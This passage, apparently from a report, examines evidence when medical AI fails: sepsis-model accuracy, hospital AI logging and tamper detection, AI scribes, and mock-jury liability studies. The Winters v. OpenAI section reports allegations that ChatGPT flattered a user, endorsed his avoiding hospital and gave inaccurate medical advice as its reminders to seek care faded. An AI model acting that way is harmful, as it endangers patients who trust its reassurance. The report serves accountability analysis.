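Without routine checks, a model's weaknesses may be discovered only if outside researchers look for them. In 2018 Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers who had examined close to 40,000 hospitalisations reported an AUC of 0.63, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. During development, Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. As a result, the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

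Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the evaluation of a sepsis model depends on which scores are included. Across 77,582 hospitalisations, they took the highest score each patient had received up to a certain point.

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
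| Scores before that and before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Some of the fall may be because less data was available early in a stay. But researchers quoted in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suspect that the model's input data encode doctors' suspicions, much as the age of a lactate test did in Bern. If so, a high score at 3 a.m. may only reflect a suspicion that had already led a doctor to order antibiotics at 2 a.m. Whether the model could have helped therefore depends on whether the high score came before the antibiotic order.

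The studies were possible because the hospital had stored the scores and treatment orders with their times, so the evidence was in hospital databases well before anyone published an analysis. Bern's team found the lactate effect in a three-month pilot, but some of its members knew the model well and were looking for such problems. In a hospital where nobody has that job, a log could go unread for as long as those earlier records did.

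Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a regression formula, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same systems, and stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the study counted only scores from before doctors recognized sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in another health system, from 0.89 to 0.75, when it counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The new version is clearly better, but its accuracy may still depend partly on what doctors already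 suspect.

Most evaluations judge such a model once per patient, so a single high score among the hundreds produced during a long stay counts as a warning. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86. That figure is closer to what an investigator needs, because the dispute will usually be about the score at a particular hour.

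The second version's scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk in the hospitals Dutta's group studied. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system in the Wong study would have needed to set its alarm at 14 and another at 37. A score of 30 would have set off the alarm in the first but not the second, so a recorded score is of little use without the threshold. At these settings, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

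Some patients also have no reliable score at the start of a stay. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30.1% of patients with sepsis already met the criteria by then, so they never had a reliable score. An investigator should expect to find no valid prediction for such a patient, which is different from finding a low one.

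Many hospitals have kept the old version. Epic told Dutta's group that 125 organisations used version 1 and 78 used version 2 in May 2025. Wong and colleagues reported that by that August, version 2 had reached 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. A chart that mentions an "Epic sepsis score" therefore also needs the version number.

### Records that a hospital may not keep

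Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would produce gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for syslog. Systems in which one language model calls several others could produce much more. To limit the volume, the protocol allows a compact record for every run and a detailed one for selected runs. A hospital might keep detailed records of every run during a trial period and after each update, then keep them only for a random sample or when something looks risky. It can also delete the detailed records sooner than the compact ones.

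Each of these ways of storing less data could remove the evidence in the head CT case. If the hospital kept detailed records for a random 5% of scans, there would be a 95% chance that it had none for the woman's scan. Choosing scans by risk would probably do no better, because "no bleed, 0.98" looks like neither an emergency nor an uncertain result. In their supplementary note on limitations, Noori and colleagues warn that such sampling favours cases that someone already recognised as unusual and underrepresents the low-risk ones that could reveal slow failures. A compact record for every scan would at least preserve the version, the score and the time. The details might still be gone if the family complained after the hospital's deletion date, unless the law required the hospital to keep them longer.

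In Bern, each record contained pointers to cells in the hospital's database instead of copies of the values, which saved space. But if a laboratory corrects a lactate result the next day and the database overwrites the old one, the pointer leads to a number that the model never saw. A move to new software can break pointers altogether, and the Bern hospital had changed its data system in 2024, before the pilot began. For large files, Noori and colleagues suggest content-addressed references. Each reference is calculated from the file's contents, so an altered file no longer matches it. The mismatch reveals the change, but the hospital can recover the original only if it kept a copy.

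The hospital's log does not capture some uses, such as when a doctor asks a consumer chatbot about a patient on a personal phone. Noori and colleagues also recommend that logging should never delay a prediction or an alert, so the software should write its messages in the background. That is sensible for patients, but an alert could then reach a doctor even if the message recording it failed. Where internet connections are unreliable, a device can store its records and send them later, but any unsent records would be lost if the device were lost.

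Since even a complete log can't prove causation, Noori and colleagues propose that hospitals grade each link between an output and an outcome by the strength of the evidence. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim for it. A department judged by the number of adverse events it logs could improve its figures by logging fewer events.

### Privacy and the patient's own access

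A detailed log contains patients' data and a minute-by-minute account of what clinicians did with it, so it needs the same protection as the medical record. Such logs also worry companies, because someone with many logged inputs and outputs could train an imitation of a commercial model or work out whether a particular patient's data had been used to train the original. Noori and colleagues therefore recommend restricted access and agreements that forbid reverse engineering.

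They also suggest keeping MedLog legally separate from the medical record by storing outputs that influence care in the patient's chart and only pointers to them in the log. In the United States, this would exclude the log from the designated record set, the files that patients have a right to obtain under the health privacy law HIPAA. Hospitals would not have to release a mass of technical data with each chart, but the woman's family could receive a complete copy of her chart without the model version, the input or the times. They also hope that patients will one day download their MedLog records along with their other health data. Hospitals would then have to make an exception to the separation or abandon it.

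### Making alterations visible

After an injury, the hospital that holds the log may also be the defendant. MedLog's messages are write-once, but an administrator with access to the underlying storage might still be able to change them. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, and altering a single character of the data produces a completely different string. In the prototype described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), each entry stores a hash calculated from its own contents and the hash before it:

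$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is entry number *i*, *h*<sub>i</sub> is its hash and *H* is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the word "GENESIS" instead.

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and someone changes the score in entry 600 from 0.98 to 0.71. A checking program recalculates each hash and reports a mismatch at 600. If the person replaces that hash as well, the mismatch moves to 601, whose hash depended on the old one. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate all the hashes from 600 to 1,000 in well under a second, and the altered chain will pass the check.

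Deleting the latest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still link together correctly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* says its chain reveals deletions, which is true for entries in the middle of the log but not for those at the end. *PerceptFence* (2026), which covers software for AI assistants that view a user's screen, acknowledges that its check accepts a log with the end cut off, or even an empty one.

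*ClinGuard* (2026), a design for AI systems that coordinate care, addresses this by periodically publishing the latest hash to a witness outside the team that runs the system. If anyone later rewrote or shortened the log, its chain would no longer match the published hash. Entries made since the last publication can still be changed undetected. If the hospital published a hash at midnight and the woman's scan arrived at 2 a.m., someone could remove the record before the next publication. Publishing hourly would therefore protect it much better than publishing daily.

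A hash chain can't show that an entry was accurate when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every run. If entries vary in length, they may also reveal something about patients, because a long entry may indicate a scan or an extensive clinical note. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes entries made of a fixed number of hashes and other fixed-length values. Such an entry can confirm that a scan is the original, but nobody can reconstruct the scan from it.

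### Common formats

An investigator may have to combine logs from the scanner, the AI supplier and the patient record, which is much easier if all three use the same vocabulary. Noori and colleagues map MedLog to existing standards so that hospitals do not need entirely new software. One of these standards is PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommendation that describes where data came from in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the head CT case, the MedLog record is an entity, the run of the detector is an activity, and the detector and the person or program that called it are agents. PROV can express how these are connected, but does not specify which medical details to keep.

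FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health data, supplies some of those details. Its AuditEvent resource records who did what, when and to which data, and other FHIR resources identify the patient, the clinician and the test result. A hospital that already uses FHIR could link a prediction to the patient number and laboratory result in the chart. MedLog relies on both standards for links and labels, while its own nine fields specify what the software should record about the model.

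DICOM (2026), the standard that scanners and image archives use, includes a service for sending records of application events to a central log. The service excludes security audit logs and does not specify how to read the central log. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have also been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a general standard for logging by AI systems, which was still a draft in 2025.

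MedLog is at an early stage. Each of the four pilots adapted it to local systems, and Noori and colleagues write that the field still has to agree on how different implementations should exchange records. The published specification, version 0.0.1, has a "metadata" field that the paper calls "header". A program searching two hospitals' logs for the time of a prediction might therefore miss it in one of them.

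## Chatbot conversations and AI-written notes as evidence

When a patient asks a chatbot about symptoms at home, the hospital's event log doesn't record the conversation. It is stored in the patient's account and on the chatbot company's servers. When a doctor uses software to record a consultation and draft the note, an outside company usually stores the recording and may delete it within days. How much an investigator can establish therefore depends on who kept the conversation or recording, and for how long.

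### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. He had used ChatGPT since June 2024, when it ran on the GPT-4o model. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, ChatGPT sent him several hundred messages with inaccurate medical advice. When he asked about numbness in his thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider. The lawyers allege that such reminders became rarer the more he used it. By March 2025, ChatGPT was giving him a dosing schedule for supplements.

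On 8 June 2025 Winters became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop the service. Paramedics examined him and told him he appeared stable. ChatGPT then attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate heart rate and blood pressure, and endorsed his plan to rest in a recliner. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "physiologically sound". In July he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT replied that it was "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs.

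OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's briefing *AI in Health Care* reports that the case has joined a group of suits over GPT-4o. In February 2026, a judge ordered the earlier suits coordinated in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and one San Francisco court handles the pretrial questions they share, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. On 1 December 2026, the families in that litigation were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, so the account of Winters' illness remains one side's allegations.

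### What the conversation can prove

A complete log with time stamps would show which symptoms Winters typed, in what order, and whether the chatbot ever advised him to seek care. Chatbot errors can start with the user. ArentFox Schiff describes an Oxford trial in which chatbots named the right condition in 94% of cases when researchers supplied the full details, while people using chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time. Users' omissions may not explain the whole gap, because naming a condition and choosing what to do are different tasks, but the log in any one case shows what the user left out.

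A complaint quotes only the messages that lawyers chose to help their client. The Winters complaint includes a graph of how often ChatGPT's replies contained a reminder to see a professional, and it alleges that the reminders eventually disappeared. Yet it also describes a June 2025 reply that mentioned discussing his symptoms with a neurologist, and another that mentioned medication "with a skilled provider". Whether those count as reminders depends on the definition, and OpenAI's lawyers will presumably argue for a broad one. Both sides need the full log to count the reminders properly, and the server's time stamps to establish when messages were sent. The complaint dates one exchange, about avoiding a rehabilitation programme, to 14 July and places it "only days after" an embolism that happened the day before.

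OpenAI probably has records that Winters has never seen. The complaint describes a moderation system that scores each message for the probability of several kinds of risk and compares the scores with thresholds. Winters knows that ChatGPT never cut off a conversation, but he can't tell whether a score came close to the threshold or whether any category covered a man describing a medical emergency. If OpenAI stored the scores, they would help show whether the system missed the danger or wasn't designed to look for it.

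The transcript is much weaker evidence of why ChatGPT gave this advice. Experts could rerun the June conversations without, for example, the saved details about Winters' faith. They would need the version of GPT-4o he used and the contents of his saved memory at the time. OpenAI updated the model several times in early 2025, and in April it extended the memory feature so that replies drew on earlier conversations. Winters asks the court to make OpenAI permanently destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it. If OpenAI destroyed the model before experts had finished their tests, nobody could run them again.

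No transcript can show what would have happened with different advice. Winters' doctors concluded that the embolism had developed because he moved too little, which suggests that weeks in the recliner caused it. ArentFox Schiff writes that the doctors blamed immobility "from following the chatbot's advice", but the complaint does not report them as saying that. Winters stayed in the recliner partly because he felt faint when he stood up, and the doctors thought that a series of smaller clots might have caused his symptoms at home. If such clots caused the dizziness in early June, he had them before his weeks in the recliner, and the charge against ChatGPT changes from causing the illness to delaying its discovery. To assess that, an investigator needs the paramedics' record from 8 June, including his pulse and oxygen level and whether they suggested going to hospital, because the chat log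 contains at most what Winters typed about their visit.

Winters can testify about how he understood the replies, but Samuel Nelson, a student, died of an overdose. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), his family alleges that ChatGPT recommended a combination of drugs to him that day. His conversations may be the only account of what he was thinking. Another father in the San Francisco litigation, Charbel Habib, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his late son's sessions. A log makes such a count possible, but the count alone doesn't show who introduced the words or what effect they had.

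General tests of a product can't show what a chatbot told a particular user. The Winters complaint cites a study of 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, in which the tool underestimated more than half of the emergencies. OpenAI launched that product in January 2026, six months after the embolism. The study raises concerns about using chatbots for triage, but it isn't evidence of what GPT-4o wrote to Winters.

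### A poisoning without a transcript

In 2025 three doctors, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, published a case in which nobody had a record of the patient's conversation with the chatbot. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. Once he had improved, he explained that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months.

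The doctors had no access to the patient's chat log. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

The blood test proves the poisoning regardless of what the chatbot wrote. The doctors' experiment shows only that ChatGPT could have suggested bromide, and they acknowledged that they would never know what the man had read. They thought the suggestion probably concerned another use, such as cleaning. Asking the question 100 times would have been better than asking it once, but it still would not have shown what he read. Suppose bromide appeared in 40 of 100 answers to the bare question and in none of 100 answers to a question that mentioned food. The blame would then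 depend almost entirely on which question the man had asked, and only his log contains that question.

Hospital charts can easily omit a chatbot's role. One of Winters' doctors rejected the dysautonomia diagnosis and described it as "self-diagnosed from the internet", so anyone who read only that note would not think to ask for a chat log. His occupational therapists did name ChatGPT. A doctor who hears that a chatbot played a part could write down which one and ask whether the patient would save the conversation, ideally before discharge.

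### How a mistake enters the medical record

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes in consultations. The software records the conversation, transcribes it with speech recognition, and uses a language model to condense the transcript into a draft note, which the doctor edits and signs. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found scribes consistently reduce the burden of paperwork. It also notes that the drafts can contain errors and omissions, and that some studies found only modest time savings.

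Some mistakes begin with speech recognition. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S* is the number of words the software got wrong, *D* the number it missed, *I* the number it added and *N* the number people actually spoke. If it misses a single "not" in a consultation of 1,000 words, the error rate is 0.1%, but the transcript may now state the opposite of what the patient said. The rate counts every word equally, so Misrai and colleagues also want vendors to measure whether the medical content survives and whether the software attributes each sentence to the right speaker. They want separate error rates for different languages and populations too, because speech recognition works less well for some accents and dialects.

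Other mistakes arise when the language model writes the draft. Suppose the woman in the head CT example mentions, while talking about her grandson, that her headache is getting worse. The model might leave this out as small talk. Or it might write "denies headache or vomiting" because notes about falls usually contain that phrase, although the doctor never asked. The doctor checks the draft from memory at the end of a night shift. She may notice an invented sentence because it is in front of her, but she is less likely to notice that something is missing.

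Once the doctor signs the note, it becomes her own account of the visit. After the bleed comes to light, an expert who reads it will conclude that she asked about headaches and the patient said no. The patient will remember otherwise, but her memory will be weighed against a record that appears to have been written at the time. The draft can also hurt the doctor by leaving out her warning to come back at once if the patient became drowsy. If someone later pastes the note into a language model for advice, the model will treat the invented sentence as a fact about the patient.

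An investigator would locate such an error by comparing the audio with the transcript, the transcript with the draft, and the draft with the signed note. Often only the last comparison is still possible. A University of Wisconsin doctor quoted in Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* explains that only the draft and the doctor's edits stay in the medical record. A disputed sentence that appears in both the draft and the signed note could have come from the speech recognition, the language model, or the patient. *Ambient AI Governance and Implementation* describes a hospital app that links its output to the exact words spoken. An investigator could use those links to find the sentence's source in seconds if the hospital still had the transcript.

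### A note that recorded consent

In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, a proposed class action filed in San Diego in November 2025, Jose Saucedo alleges that Sharp, a hospital group, recorded his July appointment with an AI scribe made by the company Abridge without asking his permission. He says he learned of the recording from his medical notes, which stated that he had been told about it and had agreed. According to the complaint, the vendor kept the audio for about 30 days.

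If the allegation is true, the sentence may have come from the language model, from a standard phrase that the software or the clinic added to every note, or from the doctor. A different party would be at fault in each case, but the signed note would look the same. A recording of the doctor asking and Saucedo agreeing would defeat his claim, but if the audio contained no such exchange, Sharp could reply that the doctor had asked before switching the recorder on. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) offers recommendations for obtaining informed consent to these tools. A separate, time-stamped consent form would be far better evidence than a line in a note that the tool itself had drafted.

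The recording is also what Saucedo objects to. A patient in his position who insists on immediate deletion protects his privacy but loses what may be the best evidence for his case.

### How long the recording lasts

Misrai and colleagues say that a second article by Gerke and Simon, published in 2026, was the first to document how differently vendors treat audio, transcripts and notes. The article found no common standard, and individual vendors' published policies support this finding. SimplePractice and Healthie, which sell software to private practices, delete their material almost immediately, while iScribeHealth's *iScribe Website FAQ* describes a fixed period during which its recordings remain identifiable for quality control. The figures for UCLA Health and Microsoft come from the Oman Observer article.

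| Organisation or product | What happens to the recording |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Dragon Copilot | Audio and transcript kept for up to 90 days |
| iScribeHealth | Audio kept for 30 days |
| UCLA Health | Audio and transcript kept for 14 days |
| SimplePractice | Audio deleted after transcription; transcript deleted once the note is signed, or after 7 days |
| Healthie | Transcript deleted once the note exists |

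The woman with the missed bleed came back after two days. Under the first three policies, the audio of her first visit would still exist, but someone would have to think to ask for it. If the missed finding had been a small tumour that nobody discovered for a year, only the note would remain under all five policies.

Hospitals delete transcripts as soon as the note is final mainly because they worry about malpractice claims, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. ProAssurance, a malpractice insurer, warns doctors that plaintiffs' lawyers already mine the data behind electronic records and that recordings could be "even more problematic". The law firm McDermott lists reasons a hospital might want to keep them anyway, including staff training, quality control and proof that a patient behaved aggressively.

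Some transcripts survive in a form that is useless to the patient. Since June 2026, SimplePractice has let customers opt in to keeping transcripts for longer, but it first removes identifying details and separates the text from the client's record. The IPCSG summary also complains that AI companies keep consultation data to train future products while hospitals delete their own copies. A company may therefore train its products on what was said at an appointment long after the patient has lost any way to find the transcript.

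### Audit, privacy and surveillance

Misrai and colleagues propose keeping the transcripts for clinical audit, which means comparing what doctors did with criteria set in advance. The hospital would delete the audio after a short period, long enough for the doctor to check the transcript or for staff to test a sample. It would keep a transcript with time stamps, labelled speakers and codes in place of names. A body independent of the doctors' managers would review a random sample, weighted by clinical risk, and all cases of certain serious types. Reviewers would apply the guideline in force on the day of the visit and could answer "insufficient information" when they could not settle a point from the transcript. Doctors could contest the findings.

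This is an argument for a policy, and nobody has tested the full scheme. The group's own pilot study suggests that such audits are feasible, but their effects on patients' trust and doctors' behaviour are unknown. A transcript also captures only reasoning spoken aloud. The doctor in the head CT example may have noticed that the patient was walking normally and never mentioned it. Misrai and colleagues therefore want auditors to read transcripts alongside the chart.

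The objections to keeping so much are serious. Patients tell doctors things they tell nobody else, and Wendy Charles said in an interview with HealthTech (2026) that quality assurance staff may listen to the recordings. Another interviewee noted that hackers have already stolen data from several hospitals. Deleting the audio solves only part of the problem. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which advises patients to refuse scribes altogether, argues that transcripts are sensitive too. Two chatbot users raised a similar concern when they sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that outside contractors review millions of private conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

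Doctors fear that employers will use the transcripts to monitor them. Misrai and colleagues propose keeping audits meant for learning strictly separate from any disciplinary process. They concede that doctors might still recite warnings to satisfy an auditor instead of listening to the patient. If that became common, transcripts would be less reliable as evidence of what patients had understood.

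The firewall also creates a problem for families. Jurisdictions differ on whether lawyers can obtain an audit transcript. If they can, hospitals have a reason to delete it early. Otherwise, an independent committee may know what the doctor said to the woman while her family has only the note.

Preserving evidence while protecting privacy seems easier for a single patient than for all patients. A hospital could normally delete audio after two weeks, but suspend deletion for a patient as soon as she returned unexpectedly or complained. In the head CT case, this would have saved the recording with little effect on anyone else's privacy. It would not help when the harm emerges a year later. For those cases, someone would have to keep the coded transcript, and someone else would have to keep the key that links the code to the patient.

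## How jurors, patients and doctors assign blame for a missed diagnosis

Even if the hospital in the head CT example had kept the scan, the log, the note and the recording, somebody would still have to decide whether the doctor was at fault. Researchers find that people blame a doctor more or less for the same mistake on the same scan depending on what the software displayed. These studies mostly use invented cases because most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest take years to get through court, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains.

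### When the software flags what the radiologist missed

A team led by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird at Brown University published a mock-jury experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. American adults judged a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. Of these participants, 652 judged a case of a missed brain bleed that left the patient with permanent brain damage, and 682 judged a case of a missed lung cancer that killed the patient.

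Each person read one of five versions. The radiologist worked without AI in one version. In two, the AI also found nothing, and in the other two it flagged the abnormality. One version of each pair added an error rate for the software. Everyone then answered a single question, which Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, quote as "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, meaning the patient or the family. The shares that did so come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

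| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also found nothing, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

At one point, Cheng and Shroff give 65.2% as the lung cancer figure for the version in which the software agreed with the radiologist, but 65.2% is the figure for the version without AI.

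The radiologist made the same error in every version, but compared with no AI, software that correctly flagged the abnormality raised the share siding with the plaintiff by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer. Software that also missed the abnormality did not significantly lower that share. So without the error rates, using AI could only hurt the defence. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

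The case of the doctor who sent the woman home after reading "no bleed, 0.98" is closest to the second row. Half of the jurors in that group still found against the radiologist, so the tool's mistake might not excuse hers. The comparison is loose because reading scans isn't an emergency doctor's main job and the jurors saw no confidence score. A displayed 0.98 might help her as the 1% error rate helped the radiologist, or it might make no difference.

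### Telling jurors how often the software is wrong

The 1% in the table is a false omission rate, and the 50% is a false discovery rate, the share of flagged scans that are normal. In the brain bleed case, the false omission rate reduced support for the plaintiff by 16 points and the false discovery rate reduced it by 24. For lung cancer, the reductions were about 7 and 6 points. With about 136 people in each group, reductions that small could easily be due to chance.

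Both rates are easy to misread. If 200 of every 10,000 head CTs at a hospital show a bleed, a tool with these two rates would flag about 204 scans, 102 of them correctly. It would clear the other 9,796, including 98 with a bleed. The tool would therefore miss almost half of all bleeds, even though only 1% of its negative results would be wrong.

Lawyers on both sides could use these numbers. If the tool and the radiologist both missed the bleed, the radiologist's lawyer might argue that even software with a 1% error rate found nothing, so the bleed must have been hard to see. The patient's lawyer could reply that the software misses half of all bleeds. If the tool flagged the bleed, the flag raised the chance of a bleed from 2% to 50% in this hospital, which is a strong reason to look again, though a lawyer could make it sound uninformative by saying that flags are wrong half the time. The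 mock jurors heard only one number and no counterargument, so the 24-point reduction may be larger than a defendant could achieve in a real trial.

It is also unclear why telling jurors the error rates helped the doctor. Bernstein suspects that people initially believe AI is "magic". The team suggests that reminding jurors that the software is imperfect may make them more forgiving of errors of perception in general. If so, the exact rate would matter little, and almost any admission that the software errs would help the doctor. The experiment tried only one value of each rate, so it is unknown whether a false discovery rate of 5% would make jurors harsher.

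### Why a stored flag is one-sided evidence

Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images in their archive, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A plaintiff's lawyer can then show the jury the scan with the missed bleed already marked. Lawsuits are common enough for this to worry radiologists. The average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 studies, or about one every seven years, according to research described in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

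A flag that a radiologist rejected is likely to reach a jury only if the flag was right, because nobody sues over a correctly dismissed false alarm. If a radiologist rejected 200 flags in a year and was right about 199 of them, the jury would see only the one mistake. A complete event log could put that mistake in context by showing the 199 correct rejections, but it could also show that the radiologist dismissed most flags within two seconds. A hospital that deleted rejected flags to protect its staff would destroy the best evidence in a careful radiologist's defense.

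Radiologists seem to reject AI flags routinely. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who use a bleed detector. Half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, which may explain much of the distrust. Still, a second reader is useful mainly when it disagrees, as with the 12 bleeds that software caught and radiologists missed in Würzburg.

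But Baird told Penn State that radiologists are also under pressure to go along with AI, because wrongly overruling it will count against them in a lawsuit. A radiologist who thinks an AI flag is wrong can avoid that risk by ordering another scan. The follow-up costs money and causes the patient anxiety and discomfort. Bernstein warns of the same "defensive medicine" in Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

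The pressure may ease with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluated software that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Liability was the radiologists' main ethical and legal worry beforehand. Some were wary at first of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images and it could not. That is a good reason to overrule a tool, but it doesn't show how a court would treat a radiologist who did so and was wrong.

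### Reading the scan once or twice

Radiologists may be able to reduce the penalty by changing the order of their work. Bernstein's team tested this in a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 and described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor ordered a CT to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen a bleed. The AI flagged the scan, the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible damage.

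In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. Of the 142 people given this version, 106 (75%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 140 people given that version, 74 (53%) sided with the patient, close to the 56% who did so in the earlier experiment when the radiologist worked without AI.

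The second patient was no better off, so the participants were rewarding effort. That is a defensible way to judge negligence, and it fits their instructions, which defined the duty as using the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. But the versions differed in both the number of readings and whether the first one came before the flag, so two readings after the flag might not have helped the radiologist. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

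To benefit from this in court, a radiologist would have to prove that the first reading took place. An access log can show that someone opened the images at 02:10 and that the AI's result appeared at 02:14, but not that anyone read the images in between. A preliminary report saved before the result appeared would be much better evidence, but Bettelheim doubts that radiologists have time to write one.

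### Advice about treatment, and experts as judges

Researchers have also tested cases involving treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's treatment advice and whose patient is then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts, rather than a lay jury, largely determine whether a doctor was negligent.

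In the story, a patient has ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and the dose given | US public (1,202) | German doctors (248) | German public (1,358) |
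|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised standard dose; doctor gave it | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| AI advised standard dose; doctor gave another | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| AI advised another dose; doctor gave it | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| AI advised another dose; doctor gave standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German doctors' averages, which on this scale must be 6.07.

All three groups rated the doctor lower for rejecting the AI's standard advice than for accepting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI and gives them a strong incentive to follow its standard advice.

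The first and last rows allow a closer comparison with Bernstein's experiment, because the doctor gives the standard dose in both and only the software's advice differs. Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points lower when the AI had recommended something else. The drop was 0.30 points among the German public and 0.24 among German doctors, though the doctors' result was not statistically significant. A doctor who gives the standard dose can therefore seem slightly less careful because the software recommended something else.

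These effects are small compared with the AI penalty. Every average in the table is above the midpoint of 4, whereas most of Bernstein's jurors found against a radiologist who used no AI. The different questions may explain part of this gap, because it is easier to accept that a careful doctor could have chosen this dose than that a radiologist who overlooked a bleed met the duty of care. The answers also date from 2023 and 2024, and Tacconelli and colleagues excluded more than two-fifths of participants, for reasons such as failing attention checks.

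### What mock trials leave out

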